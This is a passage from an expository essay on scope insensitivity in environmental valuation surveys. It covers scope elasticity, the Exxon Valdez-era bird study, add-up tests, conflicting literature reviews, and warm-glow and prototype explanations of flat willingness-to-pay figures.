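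Other evidence suggests that the fall in value per species is not limited to that survey. Amuakwa-Mensah and colleagues cite work by White and others in which average willingness to pay did not rise with the number of species conserved. In *Economies of Scope in Endangered-Species Protection*, Ando studied behaviour instead, using the comments interest groups submitted when the US government proposed to protect new species. The pattern of comments was consistent with the public being willing to pay less for each additional protected species in the same area. Nobel and colleagues found that, with other features of the surveys held constant, willingness to pay did not differ significantly between protecting one species' numbers, the variety of species in a place and the quality of a whole habitat.

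A household might therefore pay $200 a year to protect every species on the American list, an average of 20 cents each, and still truthfully offer $36 for whooping cranes if asked only about them in a survey.

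## Whether stated values respond to the number saved

A household that would pay $36 to protect cranes alone and $200 to protect every listed species may care less about each additional species. Economists can ask a simpler question about a single kind of animal, such as whether people would pay more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. Stated willingness to pay (WTP) is sensitive to scope if it rises clearly with the number saved.

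### Measuring the response

Scope elasticity is the percentage change in WTP for a one per cent change in quantity. For two quantities, Q₁ and Q₂, and the sums people offer for them:

scope elasticity = ln(WTP₂ / WTP₁) ÷ ln(Q₂ / Q₁)

The elasticity of willingness to pay with respect to the number of animals saved is 1 if the sum rises in proportion to the number, and 0 if it doesn't rise at all. If people offer $20 to save 1,000 cranes and $30 to save 10,000, the elasticity is ln 1.5 ÷ ln 10, or about 0.18. If the number saved rises a hundredfold, people would pay ten times as much at an elasticity of 0.5, about two and a half times as much at 0.2, and about 1.6 times as much at 0.1. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, proposed elasticity as a practical way to judge whether a response is large enough to matter.

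Researchers can test for sensitivity to scope between groups or within one person's answers. In a between-group test, also called an external or split-sample test, they randomly divide a sample, ask each group to value a different quantity and compare the averages. In a within-person, or internal, test, each person values several quantities in turn.

People who value several quantities one after another almost always offer more for larger ones. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in 1984 that economists had missed scope insensitivity because they relied on such tests. Someone who has just offered $20 for 1,000 cranes may offer more for 10,000 merely to be consistent. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, answered this argument with a survey about Mono Lake in California. Respondents valued a first rise in the lake's water level, valued a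 second rise even more, and put little value on a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers. They were clearly thinking about how each rise would affect the lake, but they could also compare the three levels, unlike people shown only one.

In a later foreword to the monograph by Desvousges and colleagues, Kevin Boyle complained that between-group tests require more of people than markets do, since shoppers see the alternatives before they choose. That is a reasonable defence of the respondents, but many of the sums in the species surveys came from people who saw only one quantity, and between-group tests are the better guide to whether such sums reflect the quantity at all.

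### The bird study

The best-known between-group test came out of research Exxon funded after the Exxon Valdez spill. Desvousges recalls in his preface that Exxon sent its economists a list of research ideas and that the team responded to several of them, which slightly qualifies Boyle's recollection that Exxon had no influence on the topics. The idea of asking about birds came from the team. Richard Dunford, one of the economists, had seen a newspaper article reporting that more birds died by landing in waste-oil ponds in the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the United States, than the Exxon Valdez had killed. Desvousges thought the survey would easily pass such a simple test.

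The questionnaire described the ponds and a proposed rule that would make their owners cover them with wire netting. Oil companies would pass on the cost, so most prices would rise a little. The team then asked people "what is the most that your household would agree to pay each year" for the netting. A few people who saw earlier drafts worried that children might fall into the ponds, so the team added that the ponds were in remote places.

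The three versions differed only in how many birds the covers would save each year and what share of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl this was. The number was 2,000 ("much less than 1 percent"), 20,000 ("less than 1 percent") or 200,000 ("about 2 percent").

Between 17 May and 5 June 1991, recruiters approached shoppers in two Georgia malls, one in the southern suburbs of Atlanta and one in Gainesville, a more rural area to the north. Georgia lies outside the Central Flyway, so few of the shoppers were likely to hunt or watch these birds. The shoppers were not paid and filled in the questionnaire themselves, usually in ten to twelve minutes.

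| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed questionnaires | 398 | 408 | 399 |
| Usable answers | 288 | 286 | 281 |
| Mean WTP per year | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| Median WTP per year | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Standard deviation | $187 | $132 | $166 |

The team excluded 29 per cent of the answers. About 17 per cent of respondents gave no figure, and 8 per cent gave a zero that looked like a protest. Another 3 per cent gave statistical outliers, nearly all of them $1,000 or more, and 1 per cent offered over a quarter of their income or at least $10,000.

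From 2,000 birds to 200,000, the mean rose by a tenth while the number of birds rose a hundredfold:

ln(88 / 80) ÷ ln(200,000 / 2,000) = 0.095 ÷ 4.605 ≈ 0.02

An elasticity of 1 would have raised the mean to $8,000, which nobody would expect, but even 0.5 would have raised it to $800.

Answers varied widely within each group, so the elasticity of 0.02 is imprecise. The standard deviations and sample sizes imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.1, which rules out a strong effect of the number of birds but not a weak one. The team also estimated means from equations that took account of age, hunting and attitudes. The version that showed the most sensitivity to scope gave means of $81, $80 and $123, an elasticity of 0.09.

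Carson reanalysed the data after removing the highest and lowest tenths of the answers. He found that the amount people would pay rose by about $8.50 for each additional percentage point of the bird population saved, a statistically significant increase. That comes to about $17 for saving 2 per cent of the birds, on top of the $47 people would pay for saving almost none. He concluded that the survey should probably still count as evidence of insensitivity, if one accepts evidence from quick interviews in a shopping mall.

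The questionnaire's wording is also a problem, because readers who looked at the percentages would have seen hardly any difference between "much less than 1 percent" and "less than 1 percent". The flat response from 2,000 to 20,000 birds is therefore weak evidence of insensitivity to scope. The comparison with 200,000 is stronger evidence, though 2 percent of a large population may also seem minor. The survey shows that a number can matter little to people who see it once and answer quickly. But no group faced the loss of a species, and a survey about the last 2,000 birds of their kind might have produced different results.

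The same team ran a companion study on oil spills. One group valued response centres that would limit the damage from spills of less than 50,000 gallons, and another valued a larger programme that included those centres and added others for bigger spills. Mean willingness to pay was $144 for the smaller programme and $95 for the larger one. Carson objects that the programmes are hard to compare because the centres for large spills would prevent only 75 per cent of the damage, against 90 per cent for small spills. The lower success rate might make people doubt the larger programme, but it can't alone justify paying less, because the larger programme included everything in the smaller one.

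### Lakes, wilderness and drinking water

Kahneman had found a similar pattern earlier in a short telephone survey with the economist Jack Knetsch. Toronto residents apparently offered hardly more to clean up every polluted lake in Ontario than to clean up those in one small region. Other researchers cited the finding for years, although Carson notes that neither paper reporting it included a statistical test. He read the amounts off Kahneman's published graph and found that people would pay about 50 per cent more for the whole province. That is more than the "only slightly higher" reported in the 1992 paper, but still a small premium for all the other lakes in Ontario.

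Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) collected further examples in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*. Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard found that residents of four western states would pay 28 per cent more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one. Michael Jones-Lee and co-authors found that British respondents would pay 29 per cent more to prevent three times as many road injuries. In a laboratory study by Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene, people would pay no more to save ten times as many lives. Carson and Robert Mitchell found a larger difference when they asked about the risk from chlorinated drinking water. People offered $3.78 to remove a very small risk and $15.23 to remove one about 600 times as large.

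| What people valued | Increase in quantity | Increase in WTP | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 10 times | None | 0 |
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times | 10% | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected | 57 times | 28% | 0.06 |
| Drinking-water risk removed | About 600 times | 303% | 0.22 |
| Road injuries prevented | 3 times | 29% | 0.23 |

The percentages for wilderness and road injuries are almost the same, but the wilderness survey multiplied the quantity by 57, while the road survey only tripled it. The road survey's elasticity is therefore about four times as high. Even at that elasticity, people would pay less than three times as much to prevent a hundred times as many injuries.

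An elasticity also depends on how the researcher measures quantity. In another Exxon-funded study of western wilderness, Peter Diamond and co-authors found a mean willingness to pay of $28.54 for one large area and $78.90 for all 57. The elasticity is 0.25 if quantity is measured by the number of areas, but 0.44 if it is measured in acres, because the one area contained about a tenth of the total acreage. The survey does not show which measure respondents had in mind, if either.

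### Eagles, falcons and fish

Carson and several co-authors tested whether stated values changed with the list of species a plan would help. In Los Angeles harbour, deposits of the pesticide DDT were harming the reproduction of two birds, the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, and two fish, the white croaker and the kelp bass. A group asked to value a plan to help all four species recover offered more than a group asked about a plan for the fish alone. Carson counts this among the strongest evidence for scope sensitivity, because trained interviewers questioned a large sample in person with many visual aids, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain.

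Kahneman and colleagues objected that people may like eagles and falcons more than croakers and bass. They suspected that people value a mixed list at little more than its most important member. An informal repeat of the study, using ratings of importance instead of dollars, generally fitted that idea.

The objection is sound with respect to the number of species. The harbour survey shows that people notice when a plan includes eagles, which is a real response to what they would be buying. It cannot show that they would pay more for four species than for two, because the researchers changed the kind of animal along with the number. A third group valuing only the two birds would have helped separate these effects. If that group had offered as much as the group valuing all four species, adding the fish to the birds would not have raised the amount people offered.

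### Passing the test and responding enough

A survey passes an ordinary scope test if the difference between groups is larger than chance would be likely to produce. A pass shows that people respond to quantity, but not how much. If the bird study were repeated with 5,000 usable answers in each group, and the means and standard deviations stayed the same, the $8 gap between 2,000 and 200,000 birds would become statistically significant. The survey would then pass, even though the elasticity would still be 0.02.

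A small survey can also fail a scope test despite a larger response. David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to about 30 people per group and asked them to think aloud as they answered. The means were $84, $62 and $122, an elasticity of 0.08 over the full range, and the researchers found no significant difference. Their test ignored the order of the three groups. Carson analysed the logarithms of the same answers, tested specifically for a rise with the number of birds, and found one significant at the 5 per cent level. He and Nicholas Flores did much the same with Diamond's data on three wilderness areas of different sizes, which had also failed at first.

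The NOAA panel warned against "inadequate responsiveness", which seems to require more than a statistically significant difference. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, points out that the panel's members suggested a year later that "plausible" would have been a better word. Neither word specifies what elasticity researchers should look for. Someone may reasonably want some wolves in Wisconsin but not more than a certain number, and their WTP should stop rising once there are enough.

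Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, found only three studies that allowed them to judge whether the response to scope was large enough. They concluded that it was inadequate in two. The third, a 2009 survey by David Chapman and co-authors, passed the ordinary scope test, but they argued that the response was still too small and that neither fading interest nor the availability of substitutes could explain it. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the 2012 review had misread the scenarios and that its criteria could not be applied to their survey, as with the great majority of studies. If they are right, only two studies in the review provide evidence about the size of the response.

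### The add-up test

Diamond proposed a stricter check than the ordinary scope test. Suppose a programme has two parts, A and B. The add-up test checks whether

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, once A is already provided)

This should hold however quickly a person's interest fades. By definition, someone who pays WTP(A) and gets A is exactly as well off as before. If they then pay the most they would give for B, they are still as well off as before, so the two payments together are the most they would pay for both parts. In a survey, people who learn that A is already provided have not paid for it, so they have slightly more money to spend on B, but this makes little difference with sums of $20 or $80.

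The test could distinguish people who place little value on saving more birds after the first 2,000 from people who ignore the number. The team did not run it, but could have told a fourth group of Georgia shoppers that the government was already saving 2,000 birds, then asked what they would pay to save the other 198,000. If people care mainly about the first 2,000, this group should offer about $8, because shoppers offered $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for all 200,000. If it offered another $80, the two parts would be worth $160 and the whole only $88, and no consistent set of preferences could produce both figures.

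Carson objected that early versions of the test relied on strong extra assumptions. When Diamond applied it to the bird study, for example, he assumed that people would be equally happy with a programme that stopped oil from killing birds and one that added the same number of birds to the population. The equation above doesn't need that assumption, but it does require respondents to believe that part A will go ahead whatever they say, and a survey can't guarantee this.

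Kahneman and colleagues cite a study by Michael Kemp and Christopher Maxwell as a clear violation. People offered $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when they considered it alone. Others first said what they would pay for a broad set of environmental programmes, then divided that sum among narrower and narrower parts, and the share for the oil-spill protection came to $0.29. Carson responds to such results by arguing that, under economic theory, a good should be worth less when people value it after many others. He is right that a fall is not in itself a contradiction, but the first figure is nearly 300 times the second. Substitution could explain that difference only if the other programmes left people with almost no remaining wish to protect the Alaskan coast.

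A later attempt shows how hard the test is to run well. In 2015 Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train used a questionnaire based on Chapman's to value a whole environmental programme and four parts of it, and reported that the values of the parts did not add up to the value of the whole. Whitehead disputed this in 2020, but he wrongly treated overlapping confidence intervals as proof that two figures did not differ. In his corrected analysis, the whole is worth $434 and the parts add up to $1,114. But the 95 per cent interval for the whole runs from $234 to $2,062, so he still finds no significant difference. A survey can hardly fail the test with an interval that wide, so passing it is no evidence that people's values are consistent. Chapman's original survey had valued the whole at between $245 and $328.

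### What the reviews found

The OECD chapter lists insensitivity to scope as one of the three weaknesses of contingent valuation that most worried Hausman in 2012. Reviewers had been arguing since the 1990s over how common this insensitivity is.

Carson's 1997 review lists more than 30 between-group studies in which people offered significantly more for the larger good. Non-use value was probably important in 19 of them, including one about a sea turtle's risk of extinction. He found only a handful of studies that clearly failed to show this effect, and attributed the failures to small samples, poor design, hurried interviews or doubts that the programme would work. In Kentucky, people offered less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than to preserve three-quarters of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all.

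Carson also pointed out that stated values vary widely between goods, from $0.65 for a plan to let Florida anglers catch more pompano to about $5,000 for an arthritis treatment. This refutes the idea that people give the same answer to every survey, but it is much weaker evidence that they would offer more for 200,000 pompano than for 2,000.

Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017) reached a less favourable result in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*. They reviewed between-group scope tests in 111 studies of environmental goods with at least some non-use value. When studies with mixed results were divided between passes and failures, 54 per cent failed and 46 per cent passed. The failure rate rose from 49 per cent in the period up to 2001 to 59 per cent afterwards, which counts against the expectation that better survey methods would solve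 the problem.

BP paid for this review, which appeared in a book that McFadden and Train edited after BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. According to Whitehead, BP funded every chapter except McFadden's own. Most reviewers in this dispute have worked for a party with a stake in it. Whitehead himself had worked for the State of Florida on a survey to support its case against BP, Carson had led Alaska's study of the Exxon Valdez spill, and Desvousges had worked for Exxon.

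In a separate essay, Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, criticised how Burrows and colleagues sorted the studies. They graded one as a failure although, according to its abstract, it passed. They also left out all within-person tests, and many of the studies they called mixed had passed under conditions the researchers specified. The same complaint applies to the 2012 review by Desvousges and colleagues, who by Whitehead's account found that only just over a third of studies passed.

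The published record may also overstate how often studies pass the scope test. Whitehead recounts that he and his co-authors once submitted a paper showing that their data passed under some statistical models and failed under others. A referee called this analysis "nonsense", the editor agreed, and the published version contained a single model that passed. Desvousges and colleagues then counted the paper as a pass. Other journals may have treated mixed results the same way.

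The reviews conflict less than they seem to. Carson set out to refute the claim that surveys of this kind are always insensitive to scope, and the 46 per cent pass rate supports him. If quantity never mattered, only about one test in twenty would pass by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. However, his list included goods that people use themselves, such as hunting trips and shorter hospital waits, and he counted any result significant at the 10 per cent level as a pass. None of this shows how strongly people respond to quantity when they do respond.

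On that point Burrows and colleagues provide the most useful figures. They could measure the scope elasticity in 21 studies:

| Scope elasticity | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 9 |
| From 0.1 to 0.2 | 3 |
| From 0.2 to 0.5 | 6 |
| Above 0.5 | 3 |

The median elasticity is therefore between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that people would pay between 1.6 and 2.5 times as much to save a hundred times as many animals. Whitehead rightly argues that there is no objective reason to treat 0.2 or 0.5 as the minimum for an adequate response, but he is criticising the thresholds, not the elasticities. In his own paper on the subject, he had expected most elasticities to lie between 0 and 1. The 21 studies are a small and possibly unusual part of the literature, since many surveys compare programmes that differ in more than quantity. They still suggest that a weak positive response is more typical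 than no response.

### Choice experiments

Much of the research has moved from single contingent valuation questions to choice experiments. Boyle cites Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato, who found more sensitivity to scope in a choice experiment than in a parallel contingent valuation survey. He also warns that choice experiments may overstate what people would really pay by a larger margin than contingent valuation does. Whitehead began asking each person several valuation questions instead of one after a 2017 survey that he calls a disaster.

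Every choice experiment is a within-person test, which encourages people to notice the quantities. The researcher's equation can also increase the estimated response to quantity. If it assigns the same value to each extra animal, doubling the number of animals doubles the predicted WTP, so the elasticity is 1 by assumption. An equation that allows each extra animal to add less value can reveal a weaker response.

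Scope insensitivity persists in choice experiments when researchers compare separate sets of questions. In Australian work by Gunawardena and colleagues, the total people would pay was nearly the same for three species as for five.

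## Paying for moral satisfaction, and judging by a single image

The Georgia shoppers offered about $80 a year whether the netting would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Some may have offered enough to feel they had helped. Others may have pictured one bird stuck in oil and offered an amount that seemed right for that image. Either response would make the number of birds nearly irrelevant, and psychologists have sometimes treated the two as one explanation. But only the shoppers who pictured the bird would have been paying for the birds themselves rather than for the feeling of having helped.

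### Warm glow

In 1990 the economist James Andreoni set out a model in which three things determine how well off a person is:

U = U(x, G, g)

Here x is what the person spends on themselves, G is the total amount of the public good, and g is the person's own gift. G already includes the gift, but Andreoni entered it a second time to represent warm glow, the satisfaction of giving regardless of what the gift achieves. The formula reduces to U(x, G) for someone who cares only about the outcome and to U(x, g) for someone who cares only about being a giver. Most people presumably care about both.

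A person with income M who is moved only by warm glow chooses g to make U(M − g, g) as large as possible. The number of birds doesn't appear in that problem, so it cannot affect the answer. Suppose U = ln x + 0.001 ln g and M is $50,000. The person gives until one more dollar would bring the same satisfaction as a gift as it would if they kept it:

0.001 / g = 1 / (50,000 − g), so g ≈ $50

The gift is $50 for any number of birds, whether 2,000 or 200,000. It also stays at $50 if a stranger donates a large sum to the same cause, whereas someone who cared only about the birds would cut their gift by nearly as much as the stranger gave.

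This $50 isn't willingness to pay (WTP) in the economist's sense. Saving more birds doesn't by itself make this person better off, so they would pay nothing for it. If respondents interpret "what is the most you would pay?" as "how much would you like to give?", they state how much they would donate, and the analyst mistakes that for the value of the birds.

Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, argued that people do understand the question this way. When asked for the most they would contribute to prevent starvation in Africa this year, people assume that some relief will arrive anyway and that their own money will make little difference, and they name a suitable donation. Hardly anyone works out the most they would pay to end famine completely.

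### The purchase of moral satisfaction

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992). Kahneman and Knetsch asked one group how much they would pay for better disaster preparation, and another group how much they would pay for better rescue equipment and personnel, which were only one part of that preparation. The two averages were about the same. But people who had just valued disaster preparation as a whole offered much less for the equipment and personnel than people who were asked only about those.

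Kahneman and Knetsch then asked some people how much they would pay for various causes, and others how much moral satisfaction they would expect from contributing to each, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other. People tended to offer the most money for the causes expected to bring the most satisfaction, and Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying moral satisfaction.

The economist V. Kerry Smith replied the same year. He blamed weaknesses in the survey, and thought that ordinary economic effects, such as one good substituting for another, could explain some of the pattern. His complaint about the survey has some merit, since "better equipment" leaves people to guess what they would get. Kahneman and Ritov answered that the errors people make in quick judgments usually persist, in milder form, when they think harder. They proposed the Scottish verdict of "not proven"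 for contingent valuation until its defenders showed that careful surveys avoid the problem. Kahneman and colleagues answered the economic explanation by arguing that the sums were too small for limited income to matter, and that several researchers had reminded people of substitutes without changing their answers much.

In *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, Nickerson (1995) reconsidered the evidence for this conclusion. One problem is that Kahneman and Knetsch compared averages across causes, while their hypothesis is about individuals. A few respondents with extreme and unusual answers could produce the pattern in those averages even if most people's payments had nothing to do with satisfaction. Kahneman and Ritov responded that contingent valuation also uses only averages. Kahneman and colleagues later said they had ruled out the influence of a few unusual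 people, but they were referring to newer data.

Neither reply settles what causes what. Someone who cares deeply about whales will pay more to save them and will also expect to feel good about doing so. The satisfaction may be a result of caring about the whales rather than what the person is paying for.

### Thirty-seven issues

Kahneman and Ritov collected the newer data in the summer of 1991 from 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. Each visitor read short headlines about public problems, most of them paired with a one-sentence remedy. The 37 issues included threats to elephants, kangaroo rats and Spanish moss, as well as skin cancer among farmers and toxic waste. One group said how much they would contribute through a voluntary entry on a tax form. Other groups rated how strongly they would support government action, how important the problem was, or,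 for 19 of the issues, how much personal satisfaction a contribution would bring.

The researchers ranked the issues by their average score on each measure and calculated the correlations between the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical. The figures on the diagonal show how closely a ranking matched itself when the researchers redrew the sample at random.

| | WTP | Support | Importance | Satisfaction |
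|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTP | 0.87 | | | |
| Support | 0.84 | 0.85 | | |
| Importance | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 | |
| Satisfaction | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Satisfaction predicts the ranking of payments very well, but no better than political support does, even though voting for a government programme isn't a gift. The researchers concluded that all four questions measure roughly the same thing, which is how strongly people feel about a problem. Dollars were the least efficient measure, as differences between issues accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in the sums people offered, against 16 per cent for ratings of importance. After the researchers capped answers at $100, the averages ran from $2.24 for Spanish moss to $23.96 for the burning of the South American rainforest, a narrow range for problems of such different size.

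Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993), in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, had reported a smaller study of the same kind, supported by a grant from the oil company Chevron. The rankings by payment were less reliable in that study.

Headlines differ greatly from a careful survey, so John Payne and co-authors gave 190 people five surveys of realistic length, on topics that included wolves, salmon and migratory waterfowl. The participants attended two sessions two weeks apart. In one they stated how much they would pay, and in the other they gave ratings, including one of existence value. The rank correlations ranged from 0.67 to 1.00, although five topics allow only a coarse ranking.

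### One bird in oil

The number of animals often doesn't affect payments, even though people who pay to express their feelings might feel more strongly about a larger loss. Kahneman and colleagues explained that when people judge a set of things, they tend to call up a typical member, or prototype, and judge that instead. Readers of the bird survey probably imagined an exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, unable to escape. That image is equally upsetting however many birds it stands for.

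The same habit appears in judgments that don't involve generosity. People who sit through an unpleasant film or a painful medical procedure later judge it largely by a typical moment and give little weight to how long it lasted. People also trust large samples too little, because they compare how a sample looks with what they expect and overlook its size. Kahneman and colleagues called this pattern extension neglect and considered scope insensitivity an inevitable case of it.

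Extension neglect isn't complete, because people respond to a number they can easily recognise as large or small. An annual death rate of 0.0004 per cent, the smaller risk in the drinking-water survey, is obviously tiny because of all the zeros, but few people know whether 20,000 is a lot of birds to lose in oil ponds.

Even when people take the number into account, they seem to combine it with their feelings in the wrong way. Kahneman and Ritov told groups of respondents that the population of some animal in a coastal preserve had fallen by a certain percentage, such as 50 per cent for dolphins, and varied both the animal's appeal and the size of the decline. If a dolphin matters four times as much as a less appealing animal, and the populations are equal, losing a further quarter of the population should add four times as much concern for dolphins as for the other animal. Instead, the effects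 of appeal and decline were almost perfectly additive, so a worse decline raised concern by about the same amount for every species. Michael DeKay and Gary McClelland found a similar pattern in 1996 when people ranked programmes by the species they protected and its chance of survival.

Some respondents in the dolphin study decided how much of a $40 contribution to move from a general environmental fund to the animal they were asked about. All $40 would go to the environment whatever they chose, so they could not get extra warm glow by giving more in total. Their answers followed the same additive pattern as the ratings of importance. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Scope insensitivity* later suggested a similar test, in which people decide how to spend a fixed sum that must go to charity.

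### Pandas and dots

If vivid images cause people to neglect numbers, removing the images should make the numbers matter more. Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this in *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004). They asked students to imagine that a team had found either one panda or four in a remote region and was raising money to save them. Some students saw a cute photograph for each panda, and others saw a plain dot. With photographs, they offered about the same for four pandas as for one. With dots, they offered about twice as much for four, a scope elasticity of about 0.5.

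Hsee and Rottenstreich concluded that people who judge by feeling respond to the difference between no pandas and some pandas, but hardly to any further increase. People who calculate respond more steadily as the number rises. Some students may also have cared about whether the species survived, but that wouldn't explain why replacing photographs with dots changed the answers.

Later studies give this idea only partial support. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication, by Feldman and Tam in 2021, with mixed results. The published figures are for another of the original experiments, which compared a gift of music books with a gift of cash. The effect was in the expected direction but explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in answers, compared with 2 per cent in the original.

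A larger conceptual repeat appears in *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment*. The researchers had 815 people judge pictures of strangers, meals and gadgets, either by feeling (how attractive, tasty or cool they were) or by reasoning (how intelligent, easy to prepare or useful). The participants then named the most they would pay for a friend's bundle of 5 or 10 DVDs. These are the averages for those who had made the earlier judgments only in their heads:

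| Earlier judgments | 5 DVDs | 10 DVDs | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By feeling | $24.16 | $37.45 | 0.63 |
| By reasoning | $24.91 | $58.79 | 1.24 |

Feeling did weaken the response to quantity. But even the people who judged by feeling were far more responsive to quantity than people usually are in wildlife surveys, and the effect of feeling disappeared among participants who had written down rankings or scores in the first task. In seven studies, Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020) found that quick, intuitive judgment can make each additional unit count for less or for more, depending on which other options people see.

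Gong and Baron (2011), in *The generality of the emotion effect on magnitude sensitivity*, found that when people stated what they would pay to save species or prevent illness, stronger emotion went with more sensitivity to magnitude. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the panda experiment, whose effect they reproduced only when they asked about compensation for losses. People may well judge a species by an image, but it's doubtful that strong emotion makes them ignore the number.

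### Telling the two explanations apart

Warm glow and valuation by prototype both lead to flat sums in a survey that shows each group one number. They come apart in other situations:

| Situation | If people pay for warm glow | If people judge by a prototype |
|---|---|---|
| They see a large and a small number together | Little reason to offer more for the large one | They offer more, because they can tell which is large |
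| They rate a problem's importance and give nothing | The number matters more than it does for payments | The number still matters little |
| Someone else has already paid for the same rescue | They still want to give | They have no reason to, once they picture the birds safe |
| Nobody will know who gave | They offer less if part of the pleasure is recognition | No change |
| Giving takes less sacrifice but achieves as much | The glow may fade | No change |

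In within-person tests, people respond clearly to quantity, which fits valuation by prototype better than paying for moral satisfaction. *When Is More Better?*, by Hsee and co-authors, attributes insensitivity not only to feeling but also to judging things separately and having no standard for the number. A side-by-side comparison removes the last two causes. But someone paying for a warm glow might also raise their second offer to be consistent, so the result isn't decisive.

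Other tests count more directly against warm glow. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, reviewed several that he had run with Joshua Greene. In one, they told people that the size of a public good was fixed, and that it would go ahead only if more than half of respondents were willing to pay their fair share. This made the payment less like a donation but did not make people more sensitive to quantity. Ratings of importance, which involve no gift, were also insensitive to quantity. The weak response in the British road-injury survey concerned safety devices for people's own cars, which offer little moral satisfaction.

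Baron and Greene also asked what people would pay *per death prevented* for a device that would prevent either 1 or 10 deaths a year per million drivers. If people were paying for a fixed amount of moral satisfaction, they should have offered much less per death in the larger case, because a small amount for each death would add up to a satisfying gift. They offered about the same per death in both cases, which implies paying ten times as much in total to save ten times as many lives. Baron concluded that people choose a sum based on how important a type of good is, such as saving lives, and apply it to whatever quantity the question mentions. This explanation is much closer to valuation by prototype than to warm glow, though it doesn't require a mental picture.

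There is still evidence of warm glow. In Dubé and Luo's study of purchases that included a charitable donation, buyers reported feeling less good about themselves when a large donation came with a large discount, apparently because a bargain is poor evidence of generosity. The discount doesn't make the donation less useful to the charity, so a concern with outcomes cannot explain the drop. In *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1994), Gregory Guagnano, Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern found that a model of altruism based on moral norms explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. Surveys that use taxes may therefore record less moral satisfaction than those that ask for donations.

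Anonymity can rule out a wish for applause as the motive for a gift, but not a wish to think well of oneself. The warm glow in Andreoni's model is a private feeling, so it should survive when nobody else knows about the gift. Kahneman and Ritov's questionnaires were anonymous, and about half the answers were still above zero.

There is little evidence on how people's valuations change when others have already paid. Peter Diamond and co-authors asked people to value one wilderness area on the assumption that another was already safe, and people offered just as much for the second area as for the first. This counts against the idea that people thought one protected area was enough. But it is consistent with both moral satisfaction and judgment by a single image, because the second area still needs help and still brings a picture to mind. A sharper test would be to tell people that someone had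 already paid to protect the area they were valuing.

*Framing and Social Information Nudges at Wikipedia* (2021) varied the banners that ask readers to donate to Wikimedia's German branch and surveyed people about their reasons. A banner that gave a higher number of users raised neither the warm glow people expected from donating nor the value they placed on Wikipedia. Andreoni's model would predict the unchanged glow, and the unchanged value looks like extension neglect. Another banner put the share of users who donate at less than 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. People who saw it didn't consider donating any more important, even though the lower share might have made those who cared about the outcome feel more needed. They also rated Wikipedia as less valuable.

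Warm glow can depend on the images people have in mind. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) found that people felt less good about helping some children when they were also made aware of others they could not help. The gift and its benefit were the same, so the formula U(x, g) is too simple. It leaves out how awareness of a large problem can reduce the satisfaction of a small contribution. People also give without seeing a picture. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, found no significant difference in donations between a philosophical argument for helping distant strangers and a proven appeal that showed a single child.

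### What each kind of giver would settle for

A warm-glow giver who pays $20 a year for cranes gets what they want as soon as they pay. If the charity wastes the money and the cranes die out, the giver loses nothing unless the news spoils the feeling. They may also switch to another cause that gives them the same feeling for $10. Such a person can have reasons to avoid information. Nyborg (2008), in *I Don't Want to Hear About it*, argues that people who want to fulfil their moral obligations may prefer not to learn how valuable their contributions would be, because knowing could oblige them to give more.

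Someone who judges by a prototype wants the cranes to live and is let down if the cranes die. They misjudge how much is at stake, which better information could in principle correct, but correction can backfire. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), researchers taught people that a single identified victim attracts more sympathy than a large number of victims. People then gave less to the single victim but no more to the many. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, concludes that people cannot trust their feelings to respond to mass killing, and that laws and institutions have to make up for this.

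Someone who judges by a prototype can also be content with too little. If they picture the crane on the zoo's poster, they might settle for a captive pair, as Ruth would.

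## When it is rational to ignore the number saved

If the only cranes left were a captive pair, one illness could end the species. The species would be far safer with a few thousand wild cranes, and perhaps only slightly safer still with a few hundred thousand. Someone who wants it to survive therefore has good reason to pay much more for thousands of cranes than for two, but hardly any more for hundreds of thousands, so they could fail a scope test without misjudging anything.

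### The argument from persistence

Persistence value attaches to a species continuing at all, not to each additional member. If that is what people are paying for, the case for flat payments runs:

1. A person values the survival of the species and not the number of its members.
2. Once a population is large enough, extra members hardly improve the species' chance of surviving.
3. People will pay for something only to the extent that it gives them more of what they value.
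4. So above a certain population, willingness to pay (WTP) should hardly rise with the number of animals.

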